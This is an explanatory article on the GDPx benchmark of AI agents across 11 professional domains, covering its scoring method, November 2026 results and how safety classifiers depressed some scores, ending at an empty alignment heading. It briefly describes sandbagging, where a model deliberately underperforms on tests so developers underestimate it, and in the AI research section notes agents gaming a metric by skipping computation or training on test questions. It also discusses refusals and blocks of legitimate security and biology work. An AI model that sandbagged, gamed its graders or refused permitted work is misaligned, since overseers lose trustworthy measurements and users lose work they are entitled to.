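# GDPx results by domain: where AI agents scored and why finance and legal came out at zero

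## What GDPx tests and how its scores are calculated

GDPx is a benchmark that scores AI agents on a fixed set of 206 professional tasks. The tasks come from 11 fields of work, or domains, including software engineering, chip design, biology, finance and law. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx at the start of November 2026. The best model on launch day scored 12.0 out of 100, and by November 26 a newer model had reached 19.3.

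SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter on chips and AI, which it claims has more than 200,000 readers, and sells research to institutions. Before GDPx, which tests AI models, it had built benchmarks for hardware. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) announced a test of how well AI chips perform during long coding sessions in which an agent does the work.

An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a terminal or a browser. An older kind of benchmark checks a model's answers to questions, while an agent benchmark gives the model a job to do on its own and checks the result, which might be a spreadsheet or a working program. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs many such tests, lists in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* one with 91 tasks that end in finished files and another with 657 tasks in which the model has to operate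 online business software.

Agents' work takes many steps, so one early mistake can ruin an otherwise sound result, and the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Benchmark designers must therefore decide how much credit to give partly correct work and how many times to repeat each task. SemiAnalysis's choices on both affect every GDPx score.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the newsletter post that introduced the benchmark, is dated November 2, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch date as November 1. Time zones probably explain the difference, since the first post was timestamped 2 a.m. UTC, when it was still the evening of November 1 in the United States.

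### The domains and the companies that built the tasks

SemiAnalysis wrote the tasks with 14 data partners, all specialist companies. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, the benchmark's website, matches each partner to a domain.

| Domain | Data partners |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated |
| Software engineering | Datacurve |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines |
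| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Extrapolate |
| Quant trading | Third Moment |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic |
| Biology | LatchBio |
| Alignment | Fleet |
| Finance | Living Context |
| Legal | Chakra |

Recursive self-improvement is SemiAnalysis's label for AI research and development that AI carries out. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Quant trading, the use of mathematical models to trade in markets, is a separate domain, so GDPx's finance results do not include it.

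Kan and colleagues say they brought in outside companies because they wanted tasks that the best models would solve less than 20% of the time. Those models already have broad knowledge, and a generalist trying to write tasks they fail can easily produce one that is ambiguous or impossible to do with the information supplied. Kan and colleagues argue that it takes a specialist to make a task "hard for the right reasons", and they criticize many popular benchmarks for relying on unfair tasks to be difficult.

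Kan and colleagues sought out work that the best models usually fail at, so low scores partly reflect how they chose the tasks. A score of 12.0 is therefore not an estimate of how much of a lawyer's or an engineer's ordinary week an agent could handle.

### Why SemiAnalysis chose these domains

Kan and colleagues expect "the first trillion dollars of AI revenue" to come mainly from sectors where the most capable models earn back their cost many times over, rather than from the economy at large. They chose sectors for GDPx on that basis, reasoning that if the forecast is right, anyone tracking the progress of the leading models should test them there. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

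This argument depends largely on price. The leading models are expensive to run, and Kan and colleagues wrote in late November that Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, was already not worth paying for on many tasks. A cheaper model is good enough for routine correspondence, but customers have reason to pay for the best model in chip design, where a slightly better answer may be worth a great deal.

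Despite the name GDPx, Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to choose a general benchmark's domains by each sector's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. They say the same of working through the US government's occupational taxonomy, which consists of the Standard Occupational Classification and O*NET, a Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do.

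Their main target is GDPval, which the AI company OpenAI released on September 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the company used GDP as its starting point for choosing tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, OpenAI took the nine sectors with the largest shares of US GDP, including government, healthcare and manufacturing, and within each picked the highest-earning occupations that people mostly do on a computer. The result was 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. The benchmark's paper, *GDPval* (2025), reports that the tasks are based on work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover most of the activities that O*NET lists for those occupations.

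OpenAI chose GDPval's sectors by size but the jobs within them by pay, which is a rough guide to where expensive help might be worth buying. GDPval, like GDPx, therefore does not simply mirror the economy. Both benchmarks cover finance, for example, but they differ on large sectors, such as government, that SemiAnalysis does not expect to be early buyers of the most capable AI.

GDPval and GDPx also differ in what they measure. On GDPval, an expert compares a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and the model gets a win, a tie or a loss. GDPx scores how far the model's work meets a standard of correctness for each task, without comparing it to human work. This helps explain how *GDPval* could report that the best models of 2025 were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, while stronger models a year later scored 12 or less on GDPx.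 Work can compare well with a professional's and still contain an error that reduces its score to zero under a stricter rule.

Kan and colleagues also consider GDPval dated. They say that agents barely existed when OpenAI designed it, and that its tasks are better suited to models that produce a document than to models that can work for hours with tools. They add that it is still the most popular general benchmark in announcements of new models.

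The other contrast is Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley. Kan and colleagues group it with GDPval as a broad test whose makers chose domains by GDP share or the O*NET taxonomy. According to The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026), popular models scored below 25% when the Berkeley researchers tested them across more than 50 industries. So low scores on hard professional tasks are not limited to the domains that SemiAnalysis prefers.

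Some evidence supports the part of the forecast that concerns agents. Quilici and colleagues reported in August that long, many-step agent work had grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominated commercial AI traffic. That is evidence that customers pay for agents, but much weaker evidence about which of the 11 domains they will pay for most. GDPx scores don't test the forecast itself, so a model could double its score while most of the new revenue came from customer service.

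The scoring gives each domain the same weight. Kan and colleagues argue that these fields will be the most valuable, but not that they will be equally valuable, so even a correct forecast would not settle how to combine the domains.

### From one attempt to an overall score

The default score builds up in five steps.

1. A model makes an attempt, meaning one complete run at one task.
2. The attempt earns a score between 0 and 100, under either binary or partial grading. With binary grading, the attempt earns 100 if everything the task requires is right and 0 otherwise. With partial grading, it earns credit in proportion to how much is right.
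3. The model tries each task three times, and the average of the three attempts is its score on that task.
4. The average over all the tasks from one data partner is the partner score. Where a domain has several partners, each counts equally towards the domain score.
5. The average of the 11 domain scores is the overall GDPx score.

In symbols, let *a* be the score of an attempt, *T* a task score, *P* a partner score and *D* a domain score. For a partner with *n* tasks and a domain with *k* partners:

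T = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) / 3

P = (T₁ + … + Tₙ) / n

D = (P₁ + … + Pₖ) / k

GDPx score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₁₁) / 11

The choice of grading method can affect a score more than any other step in the calculation. Suppose a task calls for ten figures, and the model gets all ten right on its first attempt but only nine on each of the other two. Under partial grading, the attempts earn 100, 90 and 90, so the task score is 93.3. Under binary grading, they earn 100, 0 and 0, so the task score is 33.3. If the model had also missed one figure on the first attempt, the task score would be 90 under partial grading and 0 under binary grading.

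Each domain has a default grading method. Finance and legal default to binary grading, though SemiAnalysis can also score them with partial grading. Such strict grading is not unusual. Artificial Analysis applies an all-pass rule to a test in which models answer questions about long PDF documents, and runs that test five times. Binary grading can make sense for professional work, since a client may have no use for a valuation with one wrong input, but it gives a nearly correct answer the same zero as a blank page. Kan and colleagues acknowledged this in late November, when they published a second leaderboard with partial grading for finance and legal to get "more signal" from the two domains, where nearly every model had scored zero at launch.

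SemiAnalysis writes GDPx scores as percentages, but an overall score of 12% does not mean that the model solved 12% of the tasks, because it averages results from binary and partial grading. With binary grading, a score of 10% means that one attempt in ten, on average, was entirely right. With partial grading, a model could score 10% by earning a tenth of the credit on each attempt, without ever completing a task correctly.

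Because the domains are weighted equally, each contributes at most 9.1 points, or one eleventh of the total. In the nine domains with a single partner, one company's tasks determine all 9.1 points. In materials science, each of the two partners accounts for about 4.5 points, and in chip design, each of the three accounts for about 3.0. A model that scored 30, 10 and 5 on the three chip-design partners' tasks would have a domain score of 15, which would add 1.4 points to its overall score.

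A single task therefore counts for more in a small domain than in a large one. If the 206 tasks were spread evenly, each would be worth just under half a point overall, and one successful attempt about a sixth of a point. In a single-partner domain with ten tasks, each task would be worth 0.9 points. If all 206 tasks had been pooled into one average, the domain with the most tasks would have dominated the result. Equal weighting avoids that, but it means a handful of tasks in a small domain can move the total.

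Cost does not affect a model's score. The website plots each model's score against its average cost per task, on a scale from $1 to $50.

### Overall scores in November 2026

SemiAnalysis had tested 20 models by the first week of November. The comparison on its website showed 13 of them.

| Model | Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9 |
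| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 3.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2.7 |

This ranking reflects the effect of safety filters as well as ability. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, safety classifiers (separate filters that block a model's input or output when it looks dangerous) sometimes stopped an attempt, which lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and other models. SemiAnalysis also publishes a ranking without those three domains, and accepts that a reader could reasonably treat either ranking as the correct one.

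The top of the table changed before the end of the month. On November 26, Kan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4. Gemini 4 Carbon still had 10.9 but had fallen from second place to fifth, and a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, was sixth with 10.1. OpenAI and Anthropic models held the top four places.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored twice as high as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did at launch, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5.1. Google's Carbon and Neon were only 0.8 points apart, a difference of less than two tasks if each task is worth about half a point.

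Kan and colleagues consider the low scores the benchmark's main strength. They note that the best model already scores above 50% when many benchmarks launch, which leaves little room to distinguish later models. The rise from 12.0 to 19.3 in under four weeks supports their view so far. But a difficult benchmark can still fail to separate models clearly. At launch, less than ten points separated the highest and lowest of the 13 models in the table, and a domain where every model scores zero cannot be used to rank them.

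A domain where a model scores zero still counts in the overall average. Opus 5.5's overall score of 12.0 is the mean of 11 domain scores, which add up to 132. If it scored zero in finance and legal, it averaged about 14.7 in the other nine. A model that scores zero in both can reach at most 81.8 overall, by scoring 100 in every other domain.

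## Results in software, chips, hardware, materials, AI research and trading

Three models shared the top places in these six domains when GDPx launched.

| Domain | Best model at launch | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Gemini 4 Carbon | Narrow |
| Chip design | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated |
| Hardware design | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated |
| Materials science | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated |
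| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | GPT-6 Astra | Clear |
| Quant trading | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated |

SemiAnalysis named these winners in the text of its launch post and put the scores in charts. The chart on its website comparing models by domain has a scale marked up to 40, so the best scores in some domains are probably well above the overall top score of 12.0. The website also has a page for each domain and a section for rollouts (attempts).

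SemiAnalysis reports no blocking by safety classifiers in these six domains, so the scores here measure the models' abilities more directly.

### Software engineering

Most professional software engineering consists of changing existing programs. An engineer has to find the relevant code, work out what the requester wants, and make the change without breaking anything else. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It reports that models still struggle to infer what a user intends, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change.

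Datacurve wrote the GDPx software tasks. According to AI Engineer's *Datacurve*, a conference organizer's profile of the company, Serena Ge and Charley Lee founded it in 2024, and it sells expert-made coding data to AI labs for training models. Datacurve collects the data through Shipd, a platform where skilled engineers compete in paid coding challenges. By October 2025, it had paid them more than $1 million and signed multimillion-dollar contracts with AI labs. Some of the models that GDPx ranks may therefore have been trained on other data from Datacurve.

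Datacurve also has its own benchmark, *DeepSWE* (2026), which is separate from GDPx but shows how the company designs tasks. It contains 113 tasks in five programming languages. Each task consists of a written instruction, a snapshot of a real open-source project, an environment in which the project runs, and a program that checks the result. The agent edits the project on its own, without internet access. The checking program then runs the edited software and tests what it does.

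Datacurve lists a task called "httpx-multipart-response-parsing". Httpx is a Python library for sending requests to websites, and judging by the name, the task is to make the library read replies that arrive in several parts. Two good engineers could write quite different code for this, and a checker written for one solution would fail the other. Datacurve's checkers therefore test only behavior that a user of the software could observe.

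Datacurve also writes its tasks from scratch so that models can't simply reproduce existing solutions. Many coding benchmarks reuse changes that a project's developers have already published, so a model may have seen the solution in training or may find it in the project's history. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve never submits its solutions to the projects concerned. The tasks cover 91 projects, whereas SWE-Bench Pro draws a much larger set of tasks from only about 40, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by a Datacurve speaker named Shi. Familiarity with a few popular projects therefore helps a model less on DeepSWE.

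DeepSWE grades each attempt as a pass or a fail, which can produce a much lower score than partial credit would. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that a team led by Xinping Lei published on November 15, shows how large the difference can be. According to *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026), the team placed 11 models in a simulated software company and gave them 101 assignments. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues held pieces of the requirements, some of which conflicted. The two best models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the problem, but each finished fewer than 8% of its assignments.

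Cognition's grading rule falls between the two. A solution earns credit for each item it satisfies on a weighted rubric written by experts, but it scores zero if it fails any item Cognition treats as essential. The rubric covers design as well as behavior because it is meant to test whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Cognition chose larger tasks for version 2.0, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files than those in version 1.1.

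| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0 | 24.3 |

These five models scored within eight points of one another on the older version. On the newer one, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder grew to 21 points, while GPT-6 Astra stayed close to Opus 5.5. A model can evidently keep up with the leaders on moderately hard coding work but fall far behind on harder work, which is what SemiAnalysis set out to test.

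Gemini 4 Carbon's narrow win on GDPx is surprising because Google's Argon was well behind the leaders on FrontierCode. But Argon also scored lower than Carbon on GDPx overall, so its FrontierCode result is weak evidence about Carbon. SemiAnalysis tested Carbon before Google made it generally available, so few outsiders could compare the result with their own experience at the time.

By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall GDPx score, yet Kan and colleagues called it "bad at SWE" (software engineering). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI lists better coding among the improvements and promises a cleaner code style. These descriptions could both be accurate, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still trail its rivals. OpenAI and SemiAnalysis may also have different work in mind. Writing tidy code for a routine change is much easier than completing a task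 written to defeat the best models.

### Chip design and hardware design

Chip designers first decide what a circuit should do, then describe its behavior, clock cycle by clock cycle, in a language that resembles computer code. Engineers call this register-transfer level, or RTL. The designers simulate the circuit to look for errors, and software translates the description into logic gates. Other tools arrange the gates and wires on the silicon. Before sending the design to a factory, the team checks that signals arrive on time and that the chip stays within its power limits. An error that gets past these checks is expensive because the company may have to correct the design and manufacture the chip again.

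The work is also getting harder. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) write in *The EDA Primer*, a SemiAnalysis guide to chip-design software, that demand for AI is making chips more complex, and that each new manufacturing process adds design rules and raises costs. Meanwhile, companies want to cut the time it takes to validate a design from years to months.

Chip design is the only GDPx domain with three data partners: Aria, Arcverex and Ergodex. Opus 5.5 had the best domain score at launch, but a model can lead the domain without leading on each partner's tasks. For example, a model that scored 30, 10 and 5 on the three partners' tasks would beat one that scored 14 on all three, even though it would be the worse choice for two of the three kinds of chip work. The GDPx website has a separate view for each partner's tasks, which a chip company would find more useful than the combined score.

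Chip work is well suited to automatic checking. A simulator can determine whether a circuit behaves as specified. Design tools also measure the circuit's size, speed and power use, so a grader can give more credit for a better design.

Opus 5.5 also led in hardware design, where Beautiful Machines was the only partner. Hardware usually means the physical equipment around a chip, such as circuit boards, housings and mechanical parts. Designers have to make sure that the parts fit together, that a factory can make them at an acceptable cost, and that the device does not overheat or break in use.

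An agent can deliver a hardware design only as a file. Without building the device, a reviewer has to simulate it, check the file against the rules of the manufacturing process or ask an expert whether it would work. Each method can miss problems that appear only in the finished device. High scores on hardware tasks would therefore be good evidence that a model can produce a plausible design, but weaker evidence that it can bring a device to production.

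### Materials science

Materials scientists look for substances with useful properties, such as a battery material that holds more charge or an alloy that survives higher temperatures. They do part of this work in a laboratory and much of the rest on a computer, where they simulate how atoms interact, predict a material's properties from its structure, interpret measurements and choose which candidates to test in experiments. An agent with only files and software can take on the computational part.

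GPT-6 Astra had the best score at launch, on tasks from ValenceForge and Emulated.

Unpublished measurements avoid two problems in designing benchmarks for this field. A model may have already read a published value, and if nobody has measured a property, the grader needs new experiments or a trusted simulation to check the model's prediction. Specialist companies can supply measurements that never appeared on the open internet, which is one reason to bring them in.

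### Recursive self-improvement

GDPx's recursive self-improvement domain tests whether an agent can do individual pieces of AI research and development, such as preparing training data, writing and debugging training code, running experiments, and making a model faster or cheaper to run. The name is ambitious, because these tasks are only one part of recursive self-improvement. The full term means a loop in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one in turn. A high score would show that an agent can do these jobs in a test, but not that the gains add up from one generation of models to the next.

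Extrapolate wrote the tasks. SemiAnalysis said GPT-6 Astra won "convincingly" at launch, the strongest wording it used for a lead in any of the six domains.

Such tasks can be large. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes another benchmark, from September 2026, with 34 tasks in AI research and other technical work, and allows an agent 20 hours for each. One task is to rebuild git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. Another is to decode speech from magnetic recordings of the brain.

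AI research often produces a number that a grader can use, such as a trained model's error rate or a program's running time. An agent that cuts running time by 20% has achieved something even if the target was 30%, so partial credit makes sense for these tasks. But a single number is easy to game. An agent might speed up a program by skipping part of the calculation, or reduce a model's measured errors by training it on the test questions. The grader has to rule out such shortcuts for the score to be valid.

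At launch, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each won one of the two domains of RSI and software engineering, even though AI research involves a lot of programming. One plausible reason for the split is that a researcher has to decide which experiment to run and what to conclude from the result, while a software engineer more often works towards behavior that someone else has specified. Differences between the two partners' tasks may also explain it.

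### Quant trading

A researcher at a quant trading firm starts with an idea about what might predict prices, gathers data and turns the idea into a trading rule. The researcher then runs the rule on past data to estimate what it would have earned, allowing for trading costs and the risk of large losses. Related work includes pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price. Some firms also act as market makers, offering to buy and sell at all times and earning the difference between the two prices.

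The main danger is a trading rule that worked in the past only by luck. If a researcher tries 1,000 worthless rules on the same data, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will look promising. A sound test therefore runs the finished rule once, on data held back from the search. Graders of trading agents face a similar problem because profit over a short period is mostly noise. They need either a long period of hidden data or tasks with definite answers, such as finding an error in a pricing model.

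Third Moment wrote the GDPx tasks, and Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch.

SemiAnalysis named a winner in quant trading but reported zeros for nearly every model in finance and legal. Finance is separate from quant trading, and its tasks came from a different company, Living Context.

GDPx's trading and finance results concern different tasks, but short summaries can easily blur this distinction. Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), a French news item written by AI agents, gives "finance quantitative", a natural translation of "quantitative finance", as an example of the work that GDPx covers. A reader who has also heard that models scored zero in finance could conclude that they failed at trading.

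The trading result is also no reason to play down the zeros. Testing a trading rule on years of prices does not show that a model can value a company from its accounts, because the two jobs use different documents and methods.

### Spikiness

SemiAnalysis calls the variation in a model's scores between domains "spikiness", and found it in all the leading models. It appears as spikes on a chart with one spoke for each domain. Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score at launch, but another model beat it in at least five of the 11 domains: software engineering, materials science, RSI, biology and cybersecurity.

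At launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6 overall and Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, scored 9.0. The overall score is an average of 11 domains, so a moderate improvement of 6.6 points in one domain would have brought Muse Wonder Full level.

Their strengths differed, however. GPT-6 Astra led in RSI and materials science. Muse Wonder Full led in cybersecurity by what SemiAnalysis called a meaningful margin, while safety classifiers lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall score. When SemiAnalysis left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, it judged Meta's models to be meaningfully behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. So although the two models were close in the overall ranking, a laboratory that wanted help with AI research would have had good reason to choose GPT-6 Astra, and a security team to choose Muse Wonder Full.

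Such near-ties can easily arise even when two models differ widely in one domain. If one model beats another by 20 points in one domain and trails it by two points in each of the other ten, their overall scores are identical, but someone who needed a model for that first domain would notice a large difference.

A spike on the chart may appear because a domain has easier tasks or gives credit more generously, which can raise every model's score there. Comparing several models in the same domain is therefore more informative. If one model scores 30 in chip design and 10 in materials science, those scores alone don't show much about its strengths. If its rivals score 15 in both, the model is strong in chips and weak in materials. Spikes can also occur by chance when a domain has few tasks.

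Other tests show the same unevenness, so it is not just a product of how SemiAnalysis built GDPx. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a common scale. GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

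SemiAnalysis also noticed that models from the same company sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses. The Astra models seem to fit this pattern. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead overall but behind in software engineering, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on GDPx but did badly in the same field. A company's models often share training data and methods, which would explain the pattern. The similarity has limits, though, since GPT-6 Astra was close behind the leader on FrontierCode 2.0 and one of the two best models on SWE-CoWork.

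Spikiness may also help explain a disagreement about GPT-6.2 Astra. In late November, Kan and colleagues observed that people on Twitter were criticizing the model and praising Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored much lower on GDPx. They argued that most of these people don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference, and that their opinions reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. They blamed the model's unpleasantness on OpenAI's training, which they said combined very heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, with poor examples of good answers. But many people who discuss new models online use them mainly for programming, which Kan and colleagues themselves found GPT-6.2 Astra to be bad at, so some of the complaints may have been accurate about programming.

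### What changed by November 26

GPT-6.2 Astra must have improved on GPT-6 Astra's launch results in at least two domains, and probably in more. Its overall score was 9.7 points higher, which is about 107 points summed over the 11 domains, and a single domain can add at most 100. Because it did poorly in software engineering, its lead depends even more on its gains in other domains.

Claude Fable 5.2 also passed Opus 5.5 in the overall ranking. That doesn't show that either new model beat Opus 5.5 in chip design, hardware design or quant trading, where it led at launch. Scores vary so much by domain that an older model can remain the best choice for a particular job even after a newer one takes first place overall.

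Kan and colleagues judged Google's models to be decisively behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic in virtually all domains, although Neon led in biology, probably because its rivals refused more tasks. Carbon was another exception, winning narrowly in software engineering at its launch, before OpenAI and Anthropic released their newer models.

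## Cybersecurity, biology and alignment: when a blocked task counts as a failure

In three of the 11 GDPx domains, a model can score low even though it is able to do the work. An attempt at a cybersecurity, biology or alignment task can fail for any of these reasons:

- The model works through the task and gets it wrong.
- A safety classifier blocks the model's input or output.
- The model refuses, meaning that it declines the task itself.

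GDPx's main score doesn't distinguish between tasks a model gets wrong and tasks a filter blocks, though the difference greatly affects what a low score means. A model that gets the work wrong lacks some skill, while a blocked model may already have the skill, and its developer could make it usable by changing the filter.

A simple formula shows how much blocking can hide. Let *b* be the share of a model's attempts in a domain that end in a block or a refusal, and *s* the average score of its other attempts. If blocked and refused attempts earn nothing, then:

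domain score = (1 − b) × s

Suppose one model averages 40 on the attempts it completes but loses 60% of its attempts to blocks. Its domain score is 16. A second model that averages 20 and is never blocked ranks higher, although its completed work scores half as much. Dividing the first model's score by 0.4 would recover the 40, but that figure might overstate its ability, since the blocked tasks could have been the hardest. A fair comparison of ability would use only the tasks that both models could attempt without being blocked.

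Agents are also more likely to be blocked than models that answer a single question, because a long task gives a classifier many chances to react. If each step had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, an agent would get through a 100-step task without being blocked only 37% of the time.

### The word "sandbagged"

At launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had "sandbagged" overall scores because of their safety classifiers. In late November, Kan and colleagues used the same word for the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The word here means that filters lowered the scores.

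In AI safety, sandbagging usually means that a model deliberately performs below its ability, for example in a test of dangerous skills, so that its developers underestimate it. A block comes from the classifier, so it is not evidence that the model was sandbagging. Sandbagging would also be harder to detect, because the model could hand in work that looks like an honest mistake, while a block or an open refusal normally shows up in the record of the attempt.

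### Cybersecurity

Much of cybersecurity is finding a system's weaknesses before an attacker does. Arithmetic wrote the GDPx tasks in this domain. *Training Frontier Models to Out-Think Hackers* (Rolls and Wolf, 2026) presents other work by the company, including a benchmark on access control, the rules for who may see or change what in a system. Arithmetic built the test environments from vulnerabilities researchers had discovered, and hid the systems' inner workings from the agent. A fixed rule decides whether the agent has succeeded, so the same result always gets the same grade. The company wants to make models better defenders. It sees a gap between surveying a system, which is easier, and making the leap of reasoning that uncovers a flaw.

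Knowing about a flaw helps both the person who repairs it and the person who wants to exploit it. A classifier given only the text of a task may be unable to tell which person is asking. A developer that tries to stop attackers will therefore probably block some legitimate work too, and a benchmark of legitimate work will count those blocks as failures.

Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first at launch. SemiAnalysis called it "the best available cyber model today by a meaningful margin" and cited it as an example of how much classifiers should influence model choice. SemiAnalysis apparently attributes at least part of the win to the classifiers on rival models.

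"Available" is an important qualification. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the powerful cyber capabilities of two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were not available to everyone. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. No model before Mythos had completed it.

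The 20 models SemiAnalysis tested for the launch included GPT-6 Astra but no Mythos model. GPT-6 Astra is a successor to GPT-5.5 and presumably has at least that model's skills, so its loss to Muse Wonder Full is only weak evidence that Meta's model is more capable. The result is better evidence that an ordinary customer could get more security work out of Meta's model in early November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both came out after SemiAnalysis made that judgment.

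BB Arena, a separate cybersecurity benchmark, ranks models quite differently from GDPx's overall ranking. It gives agents 100 test systems without their source code and counts a system as solved only if the agent proves that it has completed all four stages. In its November 25 version, BB Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first with 22 systems solved. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21, and Grok 4.7 solved 18. On GDPx, Grok 4.7 had the second-lowest overall score of the 13 models SemiAnalysis compared at launch. The difference could come from lighter filtering, a particular strength in security work, or the choice of tasks.

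BB Arena's site has a section on refusals alongside its main ranking. This section helps in interpreting results like that of Claude Haiku 5.5, which solved none of the 100 systems, because a zero could mean that the model tried and failed or that it refused. The only Meta model BB Arena lists is the older Muse Spark 1.3, which solved seven, so the site cannot be used to check SemiAnalysis's verdict on Muse Wonder Full.

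### Muse Wonder Full and Muse Wonder

Meta released two models with similar names on October 12, and the cybersecurity result belongs to the stronger one. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company offered Muse Wonder through its coding agent, Muse Code, and through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software, but restricted Muse Wonder Full to Muse Code subscribers. Park's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes the terms in more detail.

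| | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|
| GDPx overall score at launch | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Access through Meta's API | Yes | No |
| Access through Muse Code | Pay-as-you-go and all subscriptions | Subscriptions at $50 or $200 a month |
| API price per million tokens | $4 for input, $20 for output | None |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Both models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. According to Meta's documentation, which Park quotes, choosing Muse Wonder's maximum setting does not select "Full".

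The two models' GDPx scores differ by 2.2 points, which amounts to about 24 points in total across the 11 domains. A company that builds a security product on Meta's API gets the weaker model and cannot count on the result SemiAnalysis reported. SemiAnalysis also left Full out of its chart of cost against performance because the model has no public price.

Park notes that Muse Code subscriptions by default allow Meta to use customers' code and conversations to train future models. Users can turn this off, and a security team looking for unpatched flaws in its own software would have good reason to do so before it starts.

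Muse Wonder Full also has safeguards. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta trained both models to refuse requests that would assist harmful acts, while supporting defensive work such as finding flaws in code. For chemical and biological risks, the safeguards include classifiers as well as training, according to *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026). These safeguards are consistent with Muse Wonder Full completing more cybersecurity tasks than its rivals but not leading in biology. They don't show how much of its cybersecurity lead comes from skill.

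### Biology

LatchBio wrote the biology tasks. In *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology*, a talk about the company's work, Workman (2026) explained that a single experiment can now produce more data than a consumer laptop can store. An agent that helps with such work has to analyze real measurements, which takes more than textbook knowledge and programming skill.

Workman also calls for grading that accepts valid scientific alternatives. Two competent biologists can process the same measurements differently and reach somewhat different but equally defensible results. A grader that accepts only one of those results would fail good work and, like a filter, can understate ability.

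Gemini 4 Carbon had the best biology score at launch, and SemiAnalysis thought weaker safety classifiers were probably why. By November 26, another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had taken the lead. Kan and colleagues again doubted that greater ability explained the lead, and wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably had more refusals. They seem to count classifier blocks as refusals, since elsewhere in the post they describe the effect of classifiers as penalizing a model "for refusing to attempt a task".

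The other results make their explanation plausible. Google's models trailed in virtually every domain, so they are unlikely to have overtaken much stronger rivals through ability alone in one of the three where filters operate. But models from the same company often share strengths, as SemiAnalysis itself observed, so two Google models could also lead in biology because Google trains its models well for it. The share of each model's biology attempts that ended in a block or a refusal would help show which explanation is right. Kan and colleagues would be right if GPT-6.2 Astra lost most of its attempts that way and did well on the rest, but if it completed nearly all of them and still scored lower, Google's lead would reflect greater ability in biology.

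The explanation may make little difference to a biologist who needs a model today, because Neon completed more of the work. It matters more to anyone who uses the scores to judge how much AI models know about biology, because the lower-scoring models may know more.

### Alignment

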